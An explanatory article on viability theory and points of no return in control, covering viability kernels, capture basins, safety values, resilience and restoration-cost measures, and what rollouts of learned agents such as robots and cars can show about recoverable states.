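# Measuring how close AI agents come to points of no return

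## Viability kernels, capture basins and points of no return

A point of no return is the moment when a system that has not yet failed can no longer avoid failure. The idea belongs to control theory, the study of how to steer systems that change over time. It applies to anything that acts step by step, such as an aircraft, a walking robot, or a program that has learned by trial and error which action to take.

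Being near a failure is different from being past the last chance to avoid it, and either can occur without the other. A car parked a few centimetres from a cliff edge is in no danger, while one sliding fast on ice two hundred metres away may already be unable to stop in time, although nothing will look wrong for several seconds. *Learning from Outside the Viability Kernel* (2018) describes a simulated hopping robot that can also lose its last chance to recover before it falls. The robot is a mass on a springy leg, and its only decision on each hop is the angle at which the leg lands. Below a normalised hopping height of 0.675, every angle either makes the robot fall at once or makes the next hop lower, until it falls. The paper describes these states as "doomed to fail", even though the robot is still hopping.

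Massiani, Heim and Trimpe (2021) point out in *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* that a controller that only avoids failed states at each step is not safe, because it can enter a state that has not failed but from which failure is certain. The controller has to look ahead, and nobody can say beforehand how far.

### The sets

A state is everything about the agent and its surroundings that affects what can happen next. For the car, the state is its position, its speed and the grip of the road. In each state s, the agent takes an action a, and a transition rule T gives the next state, s′ = T(s, a). A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, and a trained agent is one of many possible policies. The failure set F contains the states declared unacceptable before measurement starts, and K contains all other states. The definitions below assume that the same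 action in the same state always leads to the same next state.

Jean-Pierre Aubin, the French mathematician who founded viability theory, classified states by what can still happen from them. The viability kernel, as Aubin (2011), in *Viability and Capturability*, defines it, contains the states from which at least one course of action keeps the system in K for ever:

Viab(K) = { s₀ ∈ K : there exist actions a₀, a₁, a₂, … such that sₜ ∈ K for all t ≥ 0 }

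If a state lies in K but outside Viab(K), the system eventually enters F whatever actions the agent takes. Aubin notes that Henri Poincaré studied these states and called them the "shadow" of K. A trajectory passes its point of no return when it moves from the kernel into the shadow. *Safe Value Functions* (2021), a paper on safe control, states that failure then follows in finite time. There is no general upper limit on how long that time may be.

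The capture basin concerns arrival instead of survival. Given a target C, a set of states that somebody wants to reach, it contains the states from which some course of action gets there in finite time:

Capt(C) = { s₀ : there exist actions a₀, a₁, … and a time n such that sₙ ∈ C }

Nothing in that formula forbids a route through F. The viable-capture basin, a term from Aubin (1999), in *The Method of Characteristics Revisited*, a set of lecture notes, adds the missing condition that the system stays within its constraints until it arrives:

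Capt(K, C) = { s₀ : there exist actions a₀, a₁, … and a time n such that sₙ ∈ C and sₜ ∈ K for all t ≤ n }

Finally, the invariance kernel replaces "there exist" with "for all":

Inv(K) = { s₀ ∈ K : for all actions a₀, a₁, a₂, …, sₜ ∈ K for all t ≥ 0 }

From a state in Inv(K), no choice can lead to failure. For example, a toddler in a padded room is in an invariance kernel, while one in a kitchen is at best in a viability kernel. Aubin introduced the invariance kernel mainly for inputs that nobody controls, such as disturbances, where a guarantee has to hold for every value the disturbance may take. If the inputs are instead an agent's own actions, any agent would survive from a state in the invariance kernel, but from a state that is only in the viability kernel, survival depends on the agent choosing well.

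### A spaceship with five states

*A Learnable Safety Measure* (Heim, von Rohr et al., 2019) illustrates these ideas with an example small enough to work through by hand. A spaceship hovers above the ground, and gravity pulls harder the lower the ship gets. At each step, the ship can fire its thrusters at one of two levels or let itself fall. State 5 is the crash, so F = {5} and K = {1, 2, 3, 4}.

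In state 4 the ship has not crashed, but all three actions lead to state 5. This must be true because state 4 lies outside the kernel. If an action led to a safer state, the ship could survive by taking it, and if an action kept the ship in state 4, the ship could survive by repeating it forever.

In state 3, exactly one of the three actions avoids failure, and that action keeps the ship in state 3. The other two lead to state 4 or straight to the crash. The ship can hover in state 3 forever if it never makes a mistake, but it cannot return to state 1 or 2. States 1 and 2 each have at least one action that keeps the ship within states 1 to 3. The viability kernel is therefore {1, 2, 3}, and the point of no return is the step that takes the ship out of those states, which may come one step before the crash.

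Now take the upper two states as a target, C = {1, 2}. The capture basin of C is just {1, 2}, because neither state 3 nor state 4 can reach it. If the ship sank from state 2 to state 3, it could still avoid crashing but could not return to C, so survival and return are separate properties with separate boundaries. The viable-capture basin is also {1, 2}, because a crash is permanent and no route to the target can run through it. The invariance kernel is empty if an idle ship always loses height, since a pilot who never fired the thrusters would then crash from any state.

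A continuous version of the ship, also from Heim and colleagues, gives a sense of how far a point of no return can lie from the failure itself. Let s measure how far the ship has sunk, with the crash at s = 2, and let the thrust a range from 0 to 0.5. The ship moves according to

ds/dt = 0.1 + tanh(0.75 s) − a

where the first two terms are the pull of gravity. Full thrust exactly balances gravity when tanh(0.75 s) = 0.4, which happens at s ≈ 0.56. Below that level the ship sinks whatever the pilot does. So the point of no return lies little more than a quarter of the way down, and nearly three quarters of the range consists of doomed states. From s = 0.6, a ship at full thrust takes almost seven seconds to hit the ground. The pilot resets the thrust once a second and so has about seven decisions left to make, none of which can prevent the crash.

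That proportion is not typical, because Heim and colleagues adjusted the gravity to enlarge the doomed region and create a hard test for a learning method. Heim and Spröwitz (2018), in *Beyond Basins of Attraction*, found almost the opposite in two simple models of running on springy legs. They simulated an 800 by 800 grid of states and actions for each model. Apart from unusual corner cases, nearly every action that avoided a fall at the next step also left the runner able to go on forever. Checking one step ahead is therefore nearly as good as using the kernel in these models, but it would be almost useless in the spaceship model. Which case applies depends only on the system's dynamics.

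### Finding the kernel by deletion

With a finite number of states, a simple procedure finds the kernel. It uses an equivalent definition: the kernel is the largest set such that from each of its states some action leads back into the set. Start with a list of all the states that have not failed. Delete every state that has no action leading to a state on the list. Repeat with the shorter list, and stop when a round deletes nothing. In symbols, V₀ = K and

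Vₖ₊₁ = { s ∈ Vₖ : there exists an action a such that T(s, a) ∈ Vₖ }

For the spaceship, the list starts as {1, 2, 3, 4}. The first round removes state 4 because all its actions lead to state 5, which is not on the list. The second round keeps state 3 because the ship can hover there, and keeps states 1 and 2 because each has an action that leads to a state in {1, 2, 3}. Since the second round removes nothing, the procedure stops, and the kernel is {1, 2, 3}.

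Two rounds of calculation can establish viability for all future time because every state on the final list has an action leading to another state on the list, so the agent can keep taking such actions forever. If the calculation stops early, after k rounds, the list contains exactly the states from which the system can survive k more steps. From some of those, failure may be unavoidable by step k + 1, so an unfinished calculation can leave doomed states on the list. Heim and colleagues prove that if there are n doomed states, no run that starts in one of them lasts more than n steps. A longer run would visit some state twice, and the system could then repeat that loop forever, which would make the state viable.

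The procedure may never finish when states are continuous. Aubin gives an example with no choice of action, the rule x′ = 5x(1 − x) with K the interval from 0 to 1. The first round deletes a stretch in the middle, from about 0.28 to 0.72, because the next value there exceeds 1. The second round deletes the two stretches that lead into that gap, and each later round deletes the stretches that lead into those just deleted, without end. The points that are never deleted form a Cantor set, an infinite set that contains no interval. In practice, programmers divide a continuous space into a grid of cells and accept an approximation, but the computation required grows very fast with the number of variables.

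Heim and Spröwitz run the deletion on pairs of a state and an action instead of on states alone. They begin with every pair that does not fail immediately, remove the pairs that lead to a state with no remaining pair, and repeat. The pairs that are left give the kernel and the safe actions in each of its states. State 3 of the spaceship would have only one safe action.

Engineers can give such a table to a learning agent as a list of permitted moves. *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (2026) does this for a simulated hypersonic aircraft. It reduces altitude, speed, flight angle and mass to about ten thousand discrete states and deletes those from which no sequence of permitted actions reaches the goal. The agent then learns by trial and error on the remaining states. Each state permits between one and all twenty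 of the possible combinations of throttle and angle of attack, with fewer permitted near the limits of safe flight. Since the test is whether the aircraft can still reach its goal, the remaining states are closer to a viable-capture basin than to a viability kernel.

### When survival and return coincide

Many authors use kernels and capture basins interchangeably. Heim and colleagues say that the two often coincide in practice, on the condition that the kernel is ergodic, meaning that every state in it can reach every other. Suppose the target lies inside the kernel. If the kernel is ergodic, each of its states can reach the target, so the whole kernel lies in the capture basin. Conversely, any state that can reach the target without failing on the way is viable, because the agent can go to the target and then keep the system safe from there.

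Either half of this argument can fail. One half can fail when the kernel is not ergodic, as with the spaceship, where state 3 has no way back. Heim and colleagues give a more familiar example, a walking robot that fails if it falls and cannot get up, and whose target is a particular place. If obstacles block the way, the robot can walk safely forever without reaching the target. The other half depends on the choice of target. If the spaceship's target is {4}, state 4 belongs to the capture basin because it is already in the target, but the spaceship still cannot avoid failure from there.

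When failure is not permanent, a system can break its constraints and recover, so there are more cases to distinguish. *Operationalization of Topology of Sustainable Management to Estimate Qualitatively Different Regions* (Kittel, Koch and colleagues, 2017) covers such systems, with the climate and the world economy in mind. In a "shelter", the system stays in desirable states without any intervention. In a "backwater", constant effort can keep the system in desirable states forever, but it cannot reach the shelter, which is roughly the spaceship's position in state 3. In a "lake", constant effort also works, and the system can reach the shelter, but only by passing through undesirable states. If the shelter is the target, a lake lies inside the capture basin but outside the viable-capture basin. Whoever manages the system must choose between accepting a period of failure to reach the shelter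 and continuing the effort indefinitely. Some lakes have a deadline for that choice, and missing it means crossing a point of no return that the viability kernel alone would not show.

### What the kernel depends on

The viability kernel depends on the transition rule, the permitted actions and the failure set, but not on the agent's policy, so it is the same however skilled the agent is. Heim and Spröwitz use this to compare robot legs before anyone has designed a controller for them. Two kinds of leg had the same kernel, but the leg with the nonlinear spring had many more safe combinations of state and action, which should make a safe controller easier to find.

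A change in any of the three ingredients can move the boundary even if the system's state stays the same. Suppose that a fault removes the one safe action in state 3 of the spaceship. Deletion now removes state 3 as well as state 4, and states 1 and 2 survive only if each still has an action that leads to state 1 or 2. A ship hovering in state 3 is now doomed, although it has not sunk any lower. Kittel and colleagues mark this dependence by writing the set of permitted controls as a subscript to the kernel. Their shelter is the kernel that results when the only permitted control is to do nothing.

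Adding a state to the failure set does not always shrink the kernel. Declaring state 4 a failure would leave the spaceship's kernel unchanged, because that state was already lost, whereas declaring state 3 a failure would shrink the kernel to {1, 2} at most. The kernel also depends on whether time is treated as discrete or continuous. In Aubin's example above, the step-by-step rule leaves only a scattered set of viable points. Under the differential equation dx/dt = 5x(1 − x), which looks like the continuous version of that rule, no point ever leaves the interval, so every point is viable. A kernel computed from a model therefore applies to the real system only as far as the model describes that system accurately.

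An agent inside the kernel can still fail. If a policy picks one of the two wrong actions in state 3, the ship is lost, but state 3 is still viable because another policy would have hovered. A policy is safe from every viable state only if it chooses safe actions every time. Once the policy is fixed, each state has a single future, so there is no longer a difference between "at least one" and "all". Aubin observes that viability and invariance are equivalent when the future is unique. The states from which a particular policy never fails form a set that always lies inside the viability kernel and may be much smaller. This smaller set matters if the agent will be left alone. If a backup controller or human pilot can take over in time, they have until the edge of the kernel, provided they know what to do there.

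### Origins

Viability theory began in 1976, when Aubin tried to translate into mathematics the title of *Chance and Necessity*, a book by the biologist Jacques Monod. Chance became the range of moves open to a system at each moment, and necessity became the constraints it must obey to survive. A 1942 theorem by Mitio Nagumo supplied a test for whether a system can stay inside a set: at every point of the set, the direction of motion must not point out of it. Aubin's book *Viability Theory* appeared in 1991. A later book of the same title (Aubin, Bayen and Saint-Pierre, 2011) applies the theory to aircraft landing, small submarines, renewable resource management and finance. By then, Patrick Saint-Pierre had helped develop the deletion procedure into a standard algorithm for grids.

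Control engineers arrived at the same sets in other ways. Some came to the viability kernel through the geometry of linear systems and called it the maximal controlled invariant set. Others worked with backward reachable sets, which they compute by starting from a set of states and tracing the dynamics back in time. This term can mislead because its meaning depends on whether the starting set is a target or a failure set. For a target, the backward reachable set contains the states from which some control reaches the target, which is the capture basin. For a failure set, it usually contains the states from which every control ends in failure. These are the failed and doomed states, which make up everything outside the viability kernel. Engineers commonly find backward reachable sets by solving a Hamilton–Jacobi equation, whose solution assigns each state a number that is positive on one side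 of the set's boundary and negative on the other.

Flight control still uses viability kernels. *Towards safe and optimal flight* (2026) approximates the kernel for a multirotor drone with a set deliberately kept inside the true one. The drone may therefore turn back from some states it could have survived, but the set should not include any state from which failure is unavoidable.

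## Turning the sets into a number

A state is either in the viability kernel or outside it, which is enough to define a point of no return but not to measure how close an agent has come to one. Researchers have proposed several scales for measuring this, in units from metres to years, and the same two states can rank in opposite orders on two of these scales.

A braking car illustrates these sets. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a wall 50 m away, and its brakes can slow it at up to 5 m/s². Stopping from a speed v at a deceleration a takes v²/(2a) metres, which is 40 m here, so the car can stop 10 m short of the wall. If the driver holds the speed constant instead, the car covers the spare 10 m in half a second and reaches its point of no return 40 m from the wall. The viability kernel contains every combination of distance d and speed v for which d is at least v²/10.

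### Distance to the boundary

One scale is purely geometric. Alvarez and Martin (2011), in *Geometric robustness of viability kernels and resilience basins*, define the robustness of a state s as the size of the smallest sudden jump that could carry it out of the kernel:

ρ(s) = max { α ≥ 0 : every state y with dist(s, y) < α lies in Viab(K) }

The car would be at the boundary if it were suddenly 10 m closer to the wall or 2.4 m/s faster. Measuring a jump that combines the two requires choosing how many metres count as much as 1 m/s. Physics does not determine this choice, which changes the measured distance but not the danger the car is in. If 1 m/s counts as much as 1 m, the distance to the boundary is 2.3, and the nearest boundary state is 0.5 m closer to the wall and 2.2 m/s faster. If 1 km/h counts as much as 1 m, the distance is 6.6, and the nearest boundary state is 4.2 m closer and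 5 km/h faster.

Alvarez and Martin warn that changing the distance "can radically change the conclusion". One remedy they offer is to rescale each variable to run from 0 to 1 over its permitted range. This removes the units, but the result then depends on how wide a range someone chose. The measure also treats all jumps of the same size alike, whether or not anything could cause them. For example, few events make a car 2.2 m/s faster in an instant.

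Alvarez and Martin also score whole trajectories, using either the smallest distance to the boundary or the average distance. The smallest distance is the same for an agent that comes close to the boundary once and one that stays that close all day. The average can be positive even for a trajectory that leaves the kernel.

### The safety value

Control engineers more often use the safety value. It starts from a failure margin h, a function of the current state that is positive outside the failure set and negative inside it, such as the distance to the wall. The safety value is the smallest margin that the system will meet from a state if the best possible policy takes over. In *CrossSafe* (2026), a paper on safety filters for robots, the definition is

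V(s) = max over policies π of min over times t ≥ 0 of h(sₜ)

and V satisfies the recurrence

V(s) = min { h(s), maxₐ V(T(s, a)) }

In words, the worst margin from now on is either the present one or the worst one that follows the best next action, whichever is smaller. For the car, V = d − v²/10, which is 10 m. Full braking keeps V at 10 m until the car stops, while driving at a constant 20 m/s lowers it by 20 m every second. Without disturbances, V never falls under the best policy, so any fall is margin lost through the agent's own actions. At 30 m from the wall and 20 m/s, V is −10 m, which means that even under full braking the car would need 10 m more than it has to stop.

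Two changes to the formula are common, and *Context-Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (2026) includes both. One adds a disturbance that always takes its worst possible value. If water on the road could cut the car's braking to 3.2 m/s², the car might need 62.5 m to stop, and its worst-case safety value would be −12.5 m. The other limits the calculation to a fixed number of steps, which can make a state look safe when failure is already unavoidable. A car that starts braking fully from 30 m away still has 12.5 m left after one second, so a calculation that covers only one second gives a positive value even though the crash is certain.

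*Exact Imposition of Safety Boundary Conditions in Neural Reachable Tubes* (2024) allows the margin to be any function that is zero or negative on the failure set and positive everywhere else, as long as it is Lipschitz, meaning that there is a limit to how steeply it changes. Distance is the usual choice in robotics. If an engineer measures the car's margin in centimetres instead of metres, every h is 100 times larger. The worst moment and the best policy stay the same, so V is also 100 times larger and keeps its sign. The same reasoning applies to any increasing function that keeps zero at zero. Squaring the positive margins, for example, would turn safety values of 10 and 5 into 100 and 25, so 10 does not mean "twice as safe" as 5 unless the unit itself means something.

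Using a different kind of margin can even change which car counts as safer. Suppose the margin is the time to reach the wall at the current speed, with speeds below 1 m/s counted as 1 m/s. Under full braking, the first car's margin is lowest when it has slowed to 10 m/s with 20 m to go, so its safety value is 2 seconds. A second car moving at 2 m/s, 5 m from the wall, has a safety value of 2.5 seconds. The second car is therefore safer when the margin is measured in seconds, although the first is safer in metres, with a safety value of 10 m compared with 4.6 m. Under either margin, both cars can stop before the wall.

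The problem is subtler when a failure set has several conditions. In an example in *Bounding the Distance to Unsafe Sets with Convex Optimization* (2021), a curve and a straight line bound the unsafe region. Multiplying the line's inequality by a positive constant doesn't change the region, but it changes the safety margins of nearby trajectories. The paper avoids this by measuring distance to the region, which works well for positions in space, where every axis has the same unit.

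So safety values can rank two agents on the same task if both use the same margin. Across tasks, only the signs of a robot arm's 0.3 and a car's 10 are comparable. A tester can still compare how often each agent enters states with a negative value, or convert both margins into a shared measure such as time left, which is half a second for the car at constant speed.

### The agent, the best policy and outside help

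The safety value assumes that the best possible policy takes over. An agent left to itself has its own safety value, which is the smallest margin met while its policy π chooses every action:

Vπ(s) = min over times t ≥ 0 of h(sₜ), with aₜ = π(sₜ)

Suppose that an agent drives the car and never brakes harder than 4 m/s². It needs all 50 m to stop, so its own safety value is 0 throughout and the car comes to rest touching the wall. Whether that counts as a failure depends on whether the failure set includes margins of exactly zero. The safety value at the start is still 10 m, because the car can brake harder than the agent does, but it shrinks as the agent brakes too gently. After one second the car is 32 m from the wall and moving at 16 m/s. A driver who took over then and braked as hard as possible would stop 6.4 m short of the wall, and one who took over after three seconds would stop 1.6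 m short.

A positive safety value is only reassuring if someone is actually able to brake in time. If the agent is not braking and the human driver needs a second to react, the car is 30 m from the wall when the brakes come on, and it crashes. For this driver, the state was already lost even though the safety value was 10 m.

*λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates a policy's own safety value for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot. Its margin for balance depends on the height and tilt of the robot's body, and it reverses the signs used here, so positive means unsafe. In the hardware tests, the robot's headlight turns red when the estimate first predicts a failure. The paper calls this the first non-recoverable state, but the estimate concerns one walking controller, and a different controller might still have kept the robot on its feet.

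Outside help moves the boundary the other way. Suppose the last stretch of road before the wall is a gravel bed that can stop a car at 8 m/s². The car now needs only 25 m to stop, which leaves an assisted safety value of 25 m. From 30 m away, the value is −10 m with the brakes alone and +5 m with the gravel, so that state is recoverable only with help. More options can never lower the best policy's value, so the three values always come in the same order, here 0 m for the agent, 10 m for the best policy and 25 m with help.

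*Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages* (Alvarez, Zaleski and colleagues, 2021) lists three things a manager can do about a state outside the kernel: relax the constraints, allow stronger controls, or change the system's dynamics, which is usually the hardest. *Lake eutrophication and environmental change* (Mathias, Rougé and Deffuant, 2013) defines adaptive capacity as the amount by which new policy options reduce a measure of vulnerability. If an agent's test result assumes any of these changes, it should name them, since the margin disappears without them.

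### How many safe actions remain

Heim and colleagues measure the quantity of actions that keep the system viable:

Λ(s) = size of { a : T(s, a) ∈ Viab(K) }

The size is a count when the actions form a finite list, and a length or volume in the units of the action when they form a continuous range. The spaceship in state 3 has Λ = 1, because hovering is its only safe action. A low value means the agent has to be precise. Heim and colleagues also set a reserve by picking a level λ and letting the agent take only actions that lead to states where Λ is above λ.

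For the car, suppose the driver chooses a deceleration between 0 and 5 m/s² and holds it for one second. Any choice of 2.34 m/s² or more leaves the car able to stop, so Λ is 2.66 m/s², about half the range. If the driver can choose again every half-second, every choice is safe for the first step and Λ is 5 m/s², the maximum. A car 500 m away would have the same score. Λ therefore depends on how often the agent acts, and it doesn't distinguish between states far from the boundary. At the boundary, only full braking works, and a single point in a continuous range has length zero, so a state that is just viable scores zero, the same as a doomed one.

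Λ captures tolerance for imprecise actions better than the other measures do. The two springy legs that Heim and Spröwitz compared had the same viability kernel, but the nonlinear one had 36% more safe pairs of state and action. When Heim and Spröwitz added errors to the landing angle, the leg with the ordinary spring had no safe states once errors could exceed 10.75 degrees, while the nonlinear one tolerated errors of 20 degrees. For errors below 5 degrees, however, the two legs could keep running from the same number of states, so the extra safe actions mattered only when the controller was fairly imprecise.

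### Time spent in failure

When failure is temporary, the time that it lasts is a natural scale. Doyen and Saint-Pierre introduced the time of crisis in 1997, as the least time that the system must spend outside its constraints K. Bayen and Pfeiffer (2019), in *Second-order analysis for the time crisis problem*, write it as

θ(s) = min over controls of ∫₀^∞ 1[s(t) ∉ K] dt

where the bracket equals 1 while the system is outside K and 0 otherwise. The time of crisis is zero throughout the kernel, and it can be infinite. It measures duration and takes no account of severity, so an hour just outside the limits counts as much as an hour far outside them. *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Framework with Soft Constraints for Safety-Critical Systems* (2025) uses a similar quantity, adding to the state a clock that runs only while the system violates a constraint.

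For a permanent failure such as a crash, the time of crisis is infinite from every doomed state, so it shows only whether a state is doomed. The time until failure can still distinguish between doomed states. *Safe Value Functions* uses e^(−t/τ), where t is the time until failure and τ is a time constant that the engineer picks. The value is 0 if failure never comes and 1 if it is immediate. A car that brakes fully from 30 m hits the wall after 2 seconds, which gives 0.14 if τ is 1 second and 0.82 if τ is 10 seconds. If τ is short, a certain but distant failure gives a value close to 0 and is hard to distinguish from safety.

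### Restoration cost and the lake

Martin (2004), in *The Cost of Restoration as a Way of Defining Resilience*, generalises the time of crisis to other costs. Ecologists had often used "resilience" as a metaphor, and Martin argues that its value depends on six things:

- the state of the system
- the property that people want to maintain
- the disturbances they anticipate
- the cost of restoring the property
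- the control measures available
- the time scale of interest

Let c(y) be the least cost of restoring the property from state y. The cost must be zero if the property never lapses, and infinite if it does not hold at the end of the time scale. The control measures themselves cost nothing in this calculation, because Martin assigns their expense to the institution that carries them out. If D(s) is the set of states that an anticipated disturbance could produce from s, the resilience of s is

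R(s) = min over y in D(s) of 1/c(y)

with 1/0 counted as infinity. The minimum means that the worst anticipated disturbance decides the score. If cost is time, the unit of resilience is "per year".

Martin's example is a lake that receives phosphorus from farms. Too much phosphorus turns clear water murky. If P is the phosphorus in the water and L is the yearly input from human activities, then

dP/dt = −bP + L + r P^q / (m^q + P^q)

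dL/dt = u, with −0.1 ≤ u ≤ 0.1

The lake loses phosphorus at the rate b. The last term of the first equation is the phosphorus that the sediment releases back into the water. This release is small when P is low and rises steeply as P approaches m, up to a maximum of r. Martin sets q = 8 and r = m = 1. The manager controls only u, the speed at which inputs change, because farms cannot change their methods immediately. In the cost calculations, the lake counts as clear while P is at most 0.5, farming is profitable while L is at least 0.1, and the time scale is 50 years.

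The loss rate b determines whether the lake can recover and how easily. With b = 2 the lake is reversible, so lowering the inputs undoes the damage. With b = 0.8 it is hysteretic, so once the lake has turned murky, it clears only if the inputs fall well below the level at which it turned. In the equation, the lake turns murky at an input of about 0.51 and clears at about 0.14. With b = 0.4 the lake is irreversible, because a fully murky lake would clear only if the inputs were negative, which is impossible.

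The restoration cost shows this state by state. Here, the cost is the time that P stays above the limit of 0.5. In the irreversible lake, with inputs already at the minimum of 0.1, P falls back to the limit in about 2.7 years from a start of 0.80 and in 4.2 years from 0.86. Above about 0.87, the sediment releases phosphorus faster than the lake can lose it, so P climbs towards 2.75 and the cost is infinite. In the hysteretic lake, P falls back to the limit in about one year from a start of 0.88.

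There are therefore two boundaries. Once the system leaves the kernel, the lake will turn murky or the farms will lose money, perhaps only for a while. Once it enters the region of infinite cost, no permitted policy can restore both conditions in time. If "failure" means a loss that nobody can repair, the second boundary is the point of no return. With no time limit, the states of finite cost are the kernel's capture basin, which Alvarez and Martin call the resilience basin.

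Suppose the irreversible lake is at its clear equilibrium, with P = 0.25 and L = 0.1, and the disturbance is a sudden pulse of phosphorus. If a pulse can add at most 0.25, the water stays within the limit and resilience is infinite. If it can add at most 0.55, recovery takes 2.7 years in the worst case and resilience is 0.38 per year. If it can add as much as 0.63, resilience is zero. The lake is the same in all three cases, so resilience differs only because of the largest pulse people expect.

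The score also depends on whose losses count. In the calculation above, the farmers never accept a loss. Martin also tries a weighted sum of the time the lake is murky and the farmers' losses. The policy that minimizes this sum cuts inputs below the farmers' minimum for a while, so that the lake clears sooner, then raises them again. This kind of help relaxes a constraint, but even with no phosphorus coming in, the threshold in the irreversible lake would rise only from 0.87 to about 0.94. Raising it further would require changing the lake itself.

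The restoration cost is zero everywhere in the kernel, so on its own it gives no warning as a state nears the boundary. Alvarez and Martin find the geometric distance useful here. In a version of the lake with looser limits, the safest state is about 0.36 from the boundary, while other viable states are so close that a small rise in inputs and a very small rise in phosphorus would push the lake out of the kernel.

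Both measures cover only one disturbance at a time. *Quantifying resilience to recurrent ecosystem disturbances using flow-kick dynamics* (2018) finds that distance to a threshold describes resilience well only when disturbances are very rare. The irreversible lake at rest can recover from a pulse of 0.4, which takes it to 0.65. A second pulse of 0.4 within a year and a half would push it permanently past 0.87.

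### When outcomes are random

If the same action can have different results, the question of whether a state is recoverable has a probability as its answer. The corresponding measure is the best available chance of staying within the constraints for N steps:

p(s) = max over policies π of Pr( sₜ ∈ K for all t ≤ N )

A fixed policy has its own probability of staying safe, which is never higher than the best achievable one. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the road ahead is wet, in which case the car can brake at only 3.2 m/s². At 20 m/s, the car stops in time with probability 0.9 from either 41 m or 62 m away, but on a dry road it has 1 m to spare from the shorter distance and 22 m from the longer one. Probability has no unit, so it is easier to compare across tasks than a safety value, but it can hide how thin a margin is.

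The number of steps also matters. An agent that survives each step with probability 0.999 has a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 steps and almost none of lasting 10,000. Over unlimited time, an agent with any constant risk per step eventually fails, and the kernel as defined for outcomes that are certain may be empty. Mathias, Rougé and Deffuant therefore consider whether a system can respect its constraints for a given number of steps with a given probability. For recovery, *Extending the viability theory framework of resilience to uncertain dynamics* defines a system as resilient if it can regain a property and then keep it, so a brief return by luck does not count.

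Calculating the probability also requires choosing which events to include. Rougé (2013), in *Resilience and vulnerability in the framework of viability theory*, includes ordinary variation in the dynamics and treats extreme or surprising events separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Resilience* (2017) is more general. In it, people choose which random futures are acceptable, for example with a risk measure, and a state is resilient if some adaptive strategy keeps the system's future among them.

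*From tipping point to tipping set* (Mathias, Deffuant and Brias, 2024) uses two indicators based on time instead of a single probability of success. They are the average share of a chosen period that the system spends in satisfactory states, and the median time before it first leaves them. The paper uses the median exit time because a single run that never leaves would make the average infinite. Duration matters because few people would say a lake had collapsed if it turned murky for one wet season and then cleared, even though it had crossed a threshold twice. A state is durably satisfactory if the chosen indicator is above a threshold set by the people concerned, and resilient if the system typically reaches such a state soon enough. The paper defines durable and resilient dissatisfaction in the same way.

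Usually, some states fit none of these descriptions. Mathias and colleagues call them the tipping set, a region where neither good nor bad conditions are likely to last. As the randomness shrinks to zero, this region narrows to the tipping point of the deterministic system. With randomness, the point of no return is a zone whose edges depend on the thresholds and time period people choose.

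## What sampled trajectories can and cannot show

For most learned agents, nobody can calculate the sets and scores above, because the equations are missing or the state has too many variables. Testers instead run the agent, in simulation or in reality, and record what happens. A rollout is one run of a policy from a chosen state. Rollouts can prove that a state is recoverable, but they can rarely prove that it is unrecoverable.

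### One success and a hundred failures

Suppose a tester places the braking car 45 m from the wall at 20 m/s and lets an agent drive. If the car stops in time, the starting state was viable, meaning that at least one course of action from it avoids failure. The tester doesn't need to know how the agent works or whether it would succeed from any other state. This inference requires a deterministic system, in which the same action in the same state always has the same result.

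If the car hits the wall, the tester learns only that one course of action fails. The state is doomed if every course of action fails, and an agent that picks one of 20 actions at each of 50 steps has about 10⁶⁵ possible courses. A single crash proves that the state was doomed only if the driver was following the best possible policy. No policy stops the car sooner than full braking, so a crash under full braking from 30 m is proof. But nobody knows the best policy for a humanoid robot that has started to tip over.

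In a deterministic system, a policy that always picks the same action in the same state gives the same result every time, so 100 attempts from one state count as one. Attempts are independent only if something varies, such as when the policy picks its actions partly at random. If such a policy recovers with probability p, the probability of 100 failures in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p = 0.0295. If all 100 attempts fail, the policy's success rate is therefore below about 3% at 95% confidence. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend that surgeons use a shortcut for this calculation, taking 3/n as the upper limit on the risk after n operations without a complication, provided n is above 30.

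That limit applies to the policy, not the state. Suppose the agent in the car brakes at a random strength of up to 4 m/s². It needs at least 50 m to stop, so from 45 m it always crashes. A million crashes would lower the limit on its success rate to three in a million, yet full braking would have stopped the car with 5 m to spare. Random actions also usually fail when only a few sequences of actions are safe. In state 3 of the spaceship, one action in three keeps the ship hovering, so a pilot who chooses at random hovers for ten steps with probability 1 in 59,049. The chance that a hundred such pilots all fail is 99.8%, although the state is viable.

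### Measures for a fixed policy

The asymmetry disappears if the question is about one policy, because if the system is deterministic, one long enough run from a state shows everything that can happen from there. Two measures from the study of complex systems rely on this. Their inventors had climate models and power grids in mind, but an agent with a fixed policy and its surroundings together form the same kind of system.

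In *How basin stability complements the linear-stability paradigm*, Menck, Heitzig and colleagues (2013) introduced basin stability, the probability that a system returns to a desired condition after a random and possibly large disturbance. To estimate it, they draw starting states at random from a chosen region, simulate the system from each one until its outcome is clear, and report the share that returned. For an agent, this is the share of disturbed states from which it gets back to the target by following its own policy.

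Their simplest example is a model of the Amazon, in which forest regrows if it covers more than a critical share of the land and dies out otherwise. If the critical share is 0.3 and disturbances leave any cover between 0 and 1 with equal probability, basin stability is 0.7. A drier climate raises the critical share and lowers basin stability, but it does not change the traditional measure of stability, which is how fast the forest recovers from a very small disturbance. Basin stability also depends on which disturbances are considered. If they leave any cover between 0.2 and 1 with equal probability, a forest with a critical share of 0.3 has a basin stability of 0.875.

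Basin stability ignores what happens on the way back. Hellmann, Schultz and colleagues (2015), in *Survivability of Deterministic Dynamical Systems*, illustrate the problem with a skiing penguin that goes over a cliff and slides the rest of the way to the finish on its back. Basin stability counts this as a success. Their alternative, survivability, is the share of acceptable starting states from which the system stays acceptable throughout a period t:

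S(t) = volume of states that stay in K up to time t / volume of K

In a model of the carbon cycle, Hellmann and colleagues count losing nearly all the carbon on land as a failure, even if the land would later recover. As people remove carbon from the land faster, survivability falls steadily, while basin stability stays level until the system nears a tipping point. The two measures also showed no significant correlation across the 236 nodes of a model of the Scandinavian power grid. A tester therefore can't judge whether an agent avoids failure by how often it eventually returns to normal.

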